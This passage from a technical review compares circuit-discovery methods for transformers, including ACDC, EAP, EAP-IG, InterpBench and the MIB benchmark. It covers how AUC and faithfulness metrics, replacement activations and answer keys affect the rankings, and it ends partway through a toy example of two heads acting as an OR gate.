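| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
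| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |

ACDC led on all three tasks when KL divergence was the measure. With each task's own measure, it still led on Docstring but came last on the other two.

The edge-level comparison disadvantages HISP and subnetwork probing because both select nodes. Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit, but two nodes can both matter when the edge between them does not. This disadvantage doesn't explain ACDC's lead, because ACDC still had the highest AUC on all three tasks with KL divergence (0.950, 0.890 and 0.880) when they compared nodes instead of edges.

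HISP's results with KL divergence are hard to interpret for another reason. Taken literally, its formula uses the gradient on the clean prompt, where KL divergence has zero gradient, so every node should score zero, as every edge does under EAP.

### A low AUC from a method that found only correct edges

ACDC's AUC of 0.461 on Greater-Than is below the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. But one ACDC run with the same measure, at τ = 0.01585, kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges make up about a quarter of the 262 in the answer key and cover all five types of component in the hand-found circuit.

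These results are compatible because the AUC also covers very loose cutoffs. With a task measure, ACDC discards any edge whose removal improves performance, whatever the threshold. If the known circuit contains such edges, ACDC's recall stops rising well before 100%. The pessimistic steps then keep the curve flat to the right-hand edge of the plot.

Suppose ACDC's only useful circuit had 60% recall and a 20% false-positive rate. That point is far above the diagonal, but the area under the pessimistic steps is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Joining the point to the corners with straight lines would give 0.70. ACDC can therefore score near 0.5 even when it chooses edges much better than chance. The pessimistic steps lower HISP's score much less, because HISP ranks every node and so provides many more points.

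### Zero activations and compiled models

Patching with zeros lowered most of ACDC's scores on the language tasks. With KL divergence, its AUC fell to 0.906 on Docstring, 0.701 on Greater-Than and 0.539 on IOI. Subnetwork probing scored lower on all three, with 0.428, 0.163 and 0.486.

In seven of eight edge-level comparisons, HISP had the same AUC to three decimal places with zeros as with corrupted activations. The two versions multiply the gradient by different quantities, so they should rarely produce the same ranking. It seems more likely that the matching AUCs were computed from the same scores, in which case they don't show how HISP responds to zeros.

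Conmy and colleagues also tested two models built with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights without any training. The tracr-xproportion model reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", and tracr-reverse reverses a list. Their answer keys have 10 and 15 edges:

| Model | Replacement | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tracr-xproportion | Corrupted | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
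| tracr-reverse | Corrupted | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |
| tracr-xproportion | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.829 |
| tracr-reverse | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.801 |

When activations were replaced with zeros, ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly at any positive threshold. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC also beat both other methods on tracr-reverse with corrupted activations, but their table gives ACDC 0.200 and HISP 0.577. The table is more credible, because in the same passage they describe ACDC's performance on both Tracr tasks as poor.

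*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* attributes the failure to the known circuit used as ground truth. In tracr-xproportion, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only information about each token's position. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so replacing the edge's value with the corrupted one changes nothing. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information, and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit if the researcher patches with zeros, but not if they patch with corrupted activations.

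Conmy and colleagues' answer key included this edge. When the later researchers used a key that matched corrupted activations, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. So did HISP and subnetwork probing, which the researchers had modified to score edges.

Besides the key, something else in Conmy and colleagues' setup may have contributed to the difference between the two studies. They had foreseen the problem and randomised the position information in their corrupted inputs, which should have made the edge matter, but their AUCs were still low.

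### EAP, and EAP followed by ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than, running ACDC with both KL divergence and the task measures. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the other. EAP also had the highest average AUC across the three tasks.

EAP did this even though its scores were poor estimates of measured patching effects, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. EAP also benefits from having a point on the curve for every circuit size.

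EAP is also faster than ACDC, though Syed and colleagues overstate the difference. ACDC tests each edge once, so its number of forward passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as they describe.

Running EAP and then ACDC on Docstring, with the two cutoffs varied independently, produced circuits with high recall and fewer false positives than EAP alone. ACDC can remove edges whose effects EAP overestimates, but it can't restore edges that EAP has discarded.

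If EAP first reduced the edges in GPT-2 small to 10%, ACDC would need at most about 3,300 tests instead of 32,923. But the evidence that combining them improves accuracy comes from one task. Varying two cutoffs also produces many more circuits than varying one, so some of the improvement may come from having more circuits to choose from when picking those that best match the known circuit. A stricter test would be to choose both cutoffs on one task and apply them to another.

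### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition measures how much each node contributes without using gradients or separate patching runs. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split each activation x into a relevant part β and an irrelevant part γ, so that x = β + γ. At the node under study, the relevant part is usually the difference between the node's output and its average output. Fixed rules then carry both parts through each later operation. The size of the relevant part that reaches a later node, or the logits, measures the first node's contribution. The algorithm calculates this for every node and prunes those that contribute little.

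The two parts always add up to the true activation, and Hsu and colleagues describe the method as free of approximation. But the rules involve choices about how to divide the credit. Suppose a query has the value 2, of which 1.5 is relevant, and a key has the value 4, of which 3 is relevant. Their product is 8. The method counts 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 as relevant and the remaining 3.5 as irrelevant, although 3 of that 3.5 comes from multiplying a relevant part by an irrelevant one. A different rule could count those 3 units as relevant and rank the nodes differently.

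On the three standard tasks, contextual decomposition recovered the attention heads in the hand-found circuits with an average AUC of 0.97. It took seconds, whereas ACDC often took hours and did no better on any task. EAP was about as fast but slightly less accurate on IOI and Greater-Than.

These AUCs are for attention heads, so they aren't comparable with the edge-level figures above. ACDC's node-level scores in the 2023 comparison, which average 0.907, are more comparable, but those nodes included MLPs and the separate inputs to each head. Hsu and colleagues' method may also have an advantage on IOI, because Wang and colleagues used average activations as their reference point when they found that circuit by hand.

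### Extra and missing edges in hand-found circuits

All of the AUCs on language tasks assume that the hand-found circuits are correct. Conmy and colleagues doubt this, and expect the circuits to contain unnecessary edges and to lack some important ones. They also tested how well each answer key performs when the rest of the model is patched:

| Answer key | Measure | Full model | Known circuit | KL divergence from the model |
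|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

On its own, the known Docstring circuit favours a wrong variable name on average, so ACDC's AUC of 0.982 measures agreement with a circuit that can't perform the task.

Turning a published circuit into a list of edges also involves judgement. The published Greater-Than circuit includes every connection from earlier layers to the queries of certain attention heads. Those connections would have made up more than half of the key, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs. For Docstring, they left out two heads that the original researchers had added by hand, which don't matter on these prompts. The original researchers' first circuit also lacked a head that they added later, so with a key based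 on that version, ACDC's edges for that head would have counted as errors.

*InterpBench* checked the IOI circuit directly by patching each attention head in GPT-2 small and recording how often the output changed over 10,000 prompts. Patching a head in the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for heads outside it. But for a quarter of the heads in the circuit, the rate was no higher than the median for heads outside it (0.8%). A small effect doesn't prove that a head was included by mistake, since another head may be able to replace it.

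The check also found that patching the first MLP changed the output 99.9% of the time. Conmy and colleagues' answer key includes this MLP because they added all the MLPs to the original circuit, so the key may also contain MLP edges that have no role in the task.

Unnecessary edges in a key lower the AUC much more than missing ones do. Suppose that 20% of the 1,041 edges in the IOI key don't matter, and that a perfect method ranks those edges randomly among the edges outside the key. Its AUC would be

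0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

Now suppose that the key is right about its 1,041 edges but lacks 208 others that also matter, and that the method ranks those 208 at the top. Each edge in the key would then rank below only 208 of the 31,882 edges outside it, so the AUC would still be about 0.993. ACDC's 0.869 on IOI could therefore be close to the best possible score if the key contains many unnecessary edges, but nobody knows how many it contains.

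### The replacement value also shapes the answer key

The evidence for a hand-found circuit depends on how researchers tested it. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for IOI came from patching whole nodes with mean values at specific token positions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test with small changes:

- Patching edges instead of nodes raised the result. With specific token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this setup best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.
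- Using corrupted activations instead of means generally lowered it.
- Patching at every token position also lowered it.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a higher result than averaging the logit differences first.

The results also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts gave values in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on individual prompts.

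The Docstring circuit was sensitive in the same way. When the researchers patched individual edges, it performed much better with mean values than with corrupted ones. Its discoverers had patched whole nodes, and testing edges might have made them more or less confident in the circuit.

The replacement value also changes the behaviour that the circuit has to explain. In IOI, patching with zeros tests for a circuit that includes the components for recognising that a name should come next, while patching with means tests only how the model chooses between the names. Someone who patches with zeros and compares the result with a reference circuit based on means may count correct edges as errors.

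This mismatch affects some tasks more than others. Conmy and colleagues patched with corrupted activations at all positions, while the original IOI study used mean values at specific positions. The original Greater-Than study was much closer to ACDC's setup, using corrupted activations at every position. Yet with KL divergence, ACDC had its lowest AUC on Greater-Than, so the replacement value can't be the whole explanation. The decision to leave out many of the query connections may also have contributed.

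### Training a model to contain a known circuit

Tracr models have reliable answer keys but look very different from trained networks, because most of their weights and activations are zero. *InterpBench* instead trains ordinary small transformers to carry out a chosen circuit. The training method, strict interchange intervention training, begins by assigning each node of the intended circuit to one or more nodes in the new model. It then trains the model on three tests:

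1. Patch a node in the intended circuit and the matching part of the new model, using values from another input. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
2. Patch a node in the new model that has no counterpart in the circuit. Penalise any change from the correct answer.
3. Run the new model normally and penalise wrong answers.

The second test makes the method strict. An earlier version of the method lacked this test, and its models passed the other tests even though nodes outside the intended circuit still affected the output. For the main benchmark, the researchers trained 16 models until each passed both patching tests on every validation example.

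They then compared ACDC's AUC on these models with those of four other methods. The middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC result is higher than a randomly chosen result from the other method, counting ties as half:

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC's AUC is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.028 |
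| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |

The researchers conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. A p-value of 0.099 from 16 models does not show that the two methods are equal, but any difference is probably small.

EAP did far worse here than in Syed and colleagues' comparison. The researchers found that the trained models had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until they passed every test. Small gradients would hurt EAP more than ACDC, which doesn't use them. The result may therefore reflect how these models were made more than how well EAP works on ordinary language models. In 2026, Tan and colleagues compared the two methods, also on 16 models with built-in circuits, and found a much smaller gap. ACDC was slightly ahead when each method was tested across a full range of cutoffs.

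Circuits built into models by training can also be flawed answer keys. The second training test patched only one node outside the circuit at a time, so these outside nodes could learn to compensate for one another. To discourage this in 69 models added later, the researchers patched a random half of the outside nodes together. In the original set, replacing all the outside nodes with their means left accuracy between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks. Some of the lost accuracy may come from removing nodes that compensated for one another, and some from pushing so many activations away from their normal values at once.

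The known circuits also depend on the replacement value. Nodes outside the circuits had almost no effect when the researchers patched them with means or with values from other inputs, but some had large effects when patched with zeros. In one model, zeroing the median node outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs.

### An exact method that ranked worse than chance

Mueller and colleagues used a similar training method to build one model for MIB. It has six layers with four attention heads each, and contains a simplified IOI circuit. They tested several ways of scoring its edges, including exact edge patching, which measures each edge's effect by patching it alone. Apart from the random ranking, these results all use corrupted activations:

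| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |

Exact patching measures what EAP only estimates, so its much lower score is surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and the effect of patching one edge may not predict the effect of patching several together. Either could make the ranking less informative, but an uninformative ranking should have an AUC of about 0.5. A score of 0.28 means edges in the circuit usually ranked below edges outside it.

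Ranking by signed scores could produce this pattern. Suppose three of a circuit's ten edges have large positive effects, the other seven have large negative ones, and every other edge in the model has an effect close to zero. Ranking by signed value puts the seven negative edges at the bottom of the list and gives an AUC of 0.3, while ranking by absolute value puts all ten at the top and gives an AUC of 1. Mueller and colleagues use both kinds of ranking elsewhere in MIB, depending on the measure.

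Reversing the order of the exact patching scores would change the AUC from 0.28 to 0.72, almost the same as EAP's result. The signs may be reversed for this model, but probably not in every use of the method, because exact patching did well on GPT-2 under a measure that depends on them. Comparing the AUCs from signed and absolute scores would show whether signs are the problem. Attribution patching of individual neurons also scored below chance, at 0.30, so the cause may not be specific to exact patching.

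The random score of 0.44 gives some idea of how much an AUC can vary by luck. For a random ranking of P edges in the circuit and N outside it, the standard deviation of the AUC is

√[(P + N + 1) / (12PN)]

With 20 circuit edges in a graph of 1,000, the standard deviation of the AUC for random scores is about 0.065. An AUC of 0.44 would then be unremarkable for random scores, while 0.28 would be more than three standard deviations below 0.5. The formula doesn't apply exactly to differences between two real methods, but a gap as small as the one between 0.71 and 0.73 on one model is weak evidence that either method is better.

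The larger gap between the two versions of EAP-IG may be real. Blending the activations separately at each layer takes more computation than blending only the inputs. *InterpBench* credits its version of EAP-IG to the same earlier work that Mueller and colleagues credit for blending activations, and, like their benchmark, it found a clear advantage over EAP.

Ranking methods on a single model can still be misleading. One of the 16 *InterpBench* models checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. On that model, ACDC ranked fourth of the five methods, ahead of only EAP.

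## Comparing methods by faithfulness at many circuit sizes

An ROC curve requires a correct circuit to compare against, and Tan and colleagues knew of no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers can instead measure the faithfulness of the circuits a method produces, which works for any task with suitable pairs of prompts and an output measure. Testing one circuit per method would bring back the problem of unequal cutoffs, so benchmarks measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes and compare the resulting curves.

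### From one circuit to a curve

Let m be the output measure averaged over prompts, N the full model, C a circuit, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its corrupted value. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The 85% target described earlier uses this ratio, which can fall below 0 or above 1. On IOI, the full model has a logit difference of 3.80 and the empty circuit has 0.03, so a circuit with a logit difference of 5.7 has a faithfulness of about 1.5, and one with −1 has a faithfulness of about −0.27.

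The faithfulness curve plots f(C_k) against k, where C_k is the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges. It starts at 0 for the empty circuit and ends at 1 for the full model, but it needn't rise steadily in between.

MIB accepts a single file of scores and builds the circuits itself, but a method that only labels edges as in or out has to supply a separate circuit for each size.

### Two areas under the same curve

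MIB summarises the curve with two areas, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD):

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, while the best possible CMD is 0. Mueller and colleagues use both because researchers mean two different things by "faithfulness". Some want to find the parts of a model that make it good at a task, and others want the smallest subgraph that behaves like the model, including its failures.

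These two aims conflict when a model has negative components. Suppose the helpful edges in a model contribute 6 to the logit difference, the harmful ones contribute −2, and the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0. The full model scores 4. A circuit with only the helpful edges scores 6, so its faithfulness is 1.5. Adding the harmful edges brings faithfulness down to 1, which lowers CPR but improves CMD. MIB therefore ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

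If faithfulness never exceeds 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR, so reporting both adds no information. CPR can exceed 1 only if some circuits outperform the full model. Such circuits may be useful to someone looking for components that help with a task, but they describe the full model's behavior poorly.

*Slaying the Hydra* contains an extreme case. On 12 combinations of model and task from MIB, an existing method, MAttr, had a higher CPR than the paper's own method, JuntaLearner, mostly because MAttr's circuits overshot the full model. Average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr (calculated from the sums of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations, which were 9.1 and 1.0), so MAttr was much further from the model's actual behaviour.

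### Ten sizes with very unequal weights

Nobody measures faithfulness at every possible size. MIB uses ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas underneath. Between sizes k₁ and k₂, the contribution to CPR is

(k₂ − k₁) · (f(C_k₁) + f(C_k₂)) / 2

Half of the ten sizes are at 2% or below, but the rule weights each interval by its width:

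| Circuit sizes | Share of the total area |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 5% | 4% |
| 5% to 20% | 15% |
| 20% to 50% | 30% |
| 50% to 100% | 50% |

Sizes from 50% to 100% make up half the area, and sizes up to 5% only about a twentieth. In GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, more than the 1,041 in the known IOI circuit. The circuits a person might want to study therefore have little effect on either measure.

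Suppose method A recovers 90% of the behaviour at every circuit size from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, while method B recovers nothing at 2% or below and everything from 5% upward. B has the better CMD, 0.034 against A's 0.075 (lower is better). Yet in GPT-2 small, A recovers 90% of the behaviour with about 32 edges, while B recovers none of it with 650.

The last point on the curve is the same for every method, because the full model always has a faithfulness of 1. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50% still gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

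A logarithmic size axis would give small circuits more weight, and the function in auto_circuit's *Area under curve* has an option for this. On a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%, sizes up to 5% would take up 57% of the axis and sizes above 50% only 10%. Neither axis is neutral, so faithfulness at the sizes the reader cares about is more informative than either area.

### What MIB found in 2025

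MIB covers four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A fifth model, trained to contain a known circuit, provides the AUCs discussed earlier. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a challenge set. The benchmark includes only model-task pairs in which the model answers at least 75% of questions correctly.

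Every prompt comes with a fixed corrupted version, so all methods are tested on the same pairs. Each task also has a public test set and a private one reserved for the leaderboard. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Test sets range from about 1,000 prompts for IOI to 50 for MCQA, so small differences in MCQA scores mean little.

These are CMDs on IOI, where lower is better. Except in the row for mean values, the patching methods compute their scores with corrupted activations:

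| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

The random scores are close to the 0.75 expected from circuits that recover nothing until they include the whole model. EAP and EAP-IG do far better, with CMDs of 0.01 to 0.06 in every case except EAP on Qwen-2.5. But a CMD of 0.01 doesn't guarantee that small circuits are faithful. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes of 1% or below and everything from 2% upward would have a CMD of only 0.014.

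EAP did much worse when it replaced activations with mean values. This may be partly because MIB patches all circuits with corrupted activations, which favours scores based on the same replacement.

Exact edge patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but the worst of any patching method on Qwen-2.5. Measuring each edge's effect accurately evidently doesn't guarantee a better circuit, although the smaller number of examples may also have hurt exact patching here.

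The ranking of methods changes on harder tasks. On the ARC challenge set in Llama-3.1, the CMD was 0.18 for EAP, 0.22 for EAP-IG with blended inputs and 0.37 for EAP-IG with blended activations, although blending activations had been at least as good on IOI. On arithmetic in the same model, all three methods had CMDs of 0.01 or less. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, a newer attribution method that takes gradients through a modified replacement for the model, had the best CMD on three of Llama-3.1's five tasks and the second best on the other two.

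Mueller and colleagues also found that circuits made of whole nodes were generally worse than circuits made of edges. To compare the two, MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node's output as the same fraction of those edges. Nodes near the input therefore add a lot to a circuit's measured size. In GPT-2 small, the input encoding has 445 outgoing edges and the first MLP has 408, so a circuit that includes both as whole nodes contains at least 2.6% of the graph's edges.

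That can explain failures at the smallest sizes, but not at 20% or 50%. Node-level attribution patching had CPRs of only 0.26 to 0.30 on IOI in the four models, barely above the 0.25 that a method gets for the full model alone, so its ranking of the nodes must also have been poor. But node circuits sometimes score higher than edge circuits. On MCQA in Llama-3.1, node-level attribution patching with integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG on edges.

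### Averaging scores and filtering edges

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a shared task, an open competition on a common benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Two of the teams kept existing scoring methods and tried to make better use of the scores.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined scores from several methods, on the theory that each method is biased towards different components. They tried taking the mean, a weighted mean, the maximum and the minimum of each edge's scores. The maximum works like a union of circuits, because one high score is enough to include an edge, while the minimum works like an intersection. The plain mean gave the best results.

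A mean makes sense only if the scores are on the same scale. The team assumed this for EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG, since all three estimate the same patching effect. Their best entry also included Edge Pruning, whose learned edge values have no sign. They started its training from the EAP-IG scores and restored the missing signs before averaging. On the private test sets, it compared with EAP-IG as follows:

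| Task and model | CPR, EAP-IG | CPR, combined | CMD, EAP-IG | CMD, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.89 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Average | 1.59 | 1.83 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Combining methods by averaging seems to separate helpful edges from harmful ones more reliably, but it didn't bring the circuits closer to the full model overall. CPR was already above 1 in all three cases, so the gain means that the circuits exceeded the full model by even more. CMD became slightly worse on IOI and slightly better on MCQA. These results support a narrower claim than Mondorf and colleagues' conclusion that combining methods identifies circuits more precisely.

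Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, instead changed how to select edges from EAP-IG scores. When they computed the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% for MCQA in Qwen-2.5, were positive in some samples and negative in others. They tried three remedies:

- Bootstrapping draws ten samples from the data with replacement and scores every edge on each. It keeps an edge only if the confidence interval around its mean score lies entirely beyond a threshold on one side of zero.
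- A positive–negative ratio reserves a set share of the circuit for the highest positive scores, then fills the rest by absolute score.
- Integer linear programming replaces greedy growth. It looks for the set of at most k edges with the highest total score, subject to the rule that every node in use has an edge in and an edge out (except at the two ends of the graph).

On the validation data, filtering out unstable edges raised CPR in all six model-task combinations but worsened CMD in four. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The filter may discard many weak edges that matter together, and may leave too few edges to fill the largest circuits, which have the most weight.

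For the public test sets, Nikankin and colleagues paired linear programming with bootstrapping for CPR and with the positive–negative ratio for CMD. Each pairing improved four of the six results and worsened two. Average CPR rose from 2.54 to 2.56, and average CMD rose from 0.075 to 0.077. The linear program found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy growth, but they were hardly more faithful. The team takes this as a sign that the edge scores differ from the edges' true importance, which would limit the value of finding the best circuit for a given list of scores.

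Arad and colleagues credit the entries with notable gains, but they overstate some of them by comparing results from different test sets. Their figures for EAP-IG match those for MIB's public test sets, while the entries' results come from the private ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the combination of all three selection methods has a CPR of 1.89, against 1.85 for EAP-IG in their tables. Mondorf and colleagues list 1.89 for EAP-IG on the private set, the same as the combination. For Qwen-2.5, the entry's 1.71 is above EAP-IG's public figure of 1.63 but below its private figure of 1.73.

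The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. The method's CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Exact edge patching showed a similar pattern. Success on GPT-2 small, still the usual test model, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other models.

### Many of the right nodes, none of the behaviour

Faithfulness and agreement with a known circuit can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the known IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%. A circuit can have nearly all the right nodes but lack one connection that the others depend on, and counting shared nodes gives that connection no special weight.

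They also tested whether circuit overlap shows that two tasks use the same mechanism. For each pair of tasks, they measured how much the circuits overlapped and how faithful each circuit was on the other task. Faithfulness correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. Much of this correlation comes from pairs with very low or very high overlap, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually do.

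Moderate overlap was much less informative about transfer. The hypernymy and capital–country circuits had a node overlap of 0.58, but the hypernymy circuit worked far better on the capital–country task than the reverse. Two variants of Greater-Than had a similar overlap of 0.64, and their circuits transferred well in both directions. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't show whether transfer is better in one direction. The share of one circuit that appears in the other does depend on direction, but in these tests it overestimated the similarity of several unrelated pairs.

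A faithful circuit may still lack important components. If it omits a helpful edge and an equally strong harmful one, the effects of the two omissions can cancel. Selecting edges by absolute score reduces this risk, but Hanna and colleagues had no practical test of whether a circuit was complete. Measuring faithfulness is also slow. In models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, it took longer than scoring the edges, and Hanna and colleagues used only 100 prompts per task.

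### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of the same size. They used four tasks in pretrained language models (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and one on completing acronyms) and ten InterpBench models. For each circuit, they measured:

- faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, using the KL divergence from the full model
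- behaviour on 100 other prompts, as the share of answers that match the full model's (for Greater-Than, the share of valid years)

The behaviour test always replaced the activations on excluded edges with activations from other prompts. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with better faithfulness has worse behaviour.

The first experiment started from a known circuit and used no discovery method. The researchers replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with others, keeping the circuit's size constant. When both tests used activations from other prompts, ranking by faithfulness put 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits in the wrong order on the four language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench models.

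They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits from the same method. The table shows the average agreement with the full model on IOI, where every circuit had 963 edges, and the misranking results for all four language-model tasks:

| Method | Agreement on IOI | Pairs misranked | Average loss when misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
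| EAP-IG | 98.1% | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 94.7% | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 85.6% | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Changing the measure didn't solve the misranking problem. Across all four methods, the rate was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with the probability difference.

Most of these mistakes are small. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one percentage point is one prompt, so many misranked pairs were probably close to ties. That would also explain why EAP-IG had the highest rate, since its circuits were nearly all good and differed little. In the first experiment, though, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs on the language-model tasks involved a loss of at least five points.

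Misranking rates were often much higher when the researchers measured faithfulness by replacing activations with zeros. On Greater-Than, this measure misranked 53.4% of the pairs of edited circuits, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But the behaviour test still used activations from other prompts as replacements, so this result partly reflects the difference between the two replacement methods.

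Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Patching the excluded edges changes the inputs to the remaining edges, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the changed inputs rather than because it matches the model's normal computation. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with an average loss of 3.4 points. For each pair, they restored the normal activations on up to 50 random selections of the excluded edges, trying one selection at a time. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges was enough.

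This is good evidence that the replaced activations can determine which circuit looks better, but weaker evidence that they cause most misrankings, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a close result. The behaviour test also patches the excluded edges, so it too is subject to context distortion.

A small difference in faithfulness, such as a CMD gap of 0.01, is slight evidence that one method is better than another, but the gap between 0.02 and 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 is far too large to treat as a near tie.

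### Comparing circuits by weight

Hanna and colleagues think that comparing circuits with edges weighted by importance might close much of the gap between overlap and faithfulness. They suggest a weighted graph edit distance, in which adding or removing an important edge counts for more than adding or removing a minor one. Because this requires edge scores, they encourage researchers to publish them along with their circuits.

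Suppose a circuit has one edge with a score of 2.0 and nine with scores of 0.1. A second circuit replaces the strong edge with a different edge that scores 0.1 and keeps the other nine. The circuits share 9 of 11 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.82. Weighted by score, they share 0.9 out of a total of 3.0, or 0.30. If the scores are accurate, the weighted overlap is a better indication that the second circuit may not work.

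*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a toolkit that makes scores easier to share. Its common file format stores scores with the model, task, method and settings that produced them. The toolkit compares repeated runs by the overlap of their circuits and by the rank correlation of their scores, which needs no cutoff. However, it stores scores for nodes or neurons, so it doesn't provide the edge scores that Hanna and colleagues ask for.

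Publishing the scores would also make faithfulness results easier to check. Other researchers could rebuild the whole curve, test the circuits with different replacement activations, and calculate an area under it that gives more weight to circuits small enough to study.

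## Why an edge's score depends on the other edges and on the prompts

To score an edge, a researcher patches it, leaves all the others unpatched, and averages the effect over a set of prompts. The score can be very different if some of the other edges are already patched, or if the prompts are worded differently.

### Two inputs that can replace each other

Conmy and colleagues built a toy model to show how badly single-edge tests can fail. It has one layer with two attention heads, whose outputs x and y go to an MLP that computes

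1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. On the model's only prompt, both heads output 1, so the MLP outputs 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. Replacing one head's output with zero gives 1 − ReLU(0), which is still 1. Replacing both gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. The MLP therefore works as an OR gate that outputs 1 if at least one head is active.

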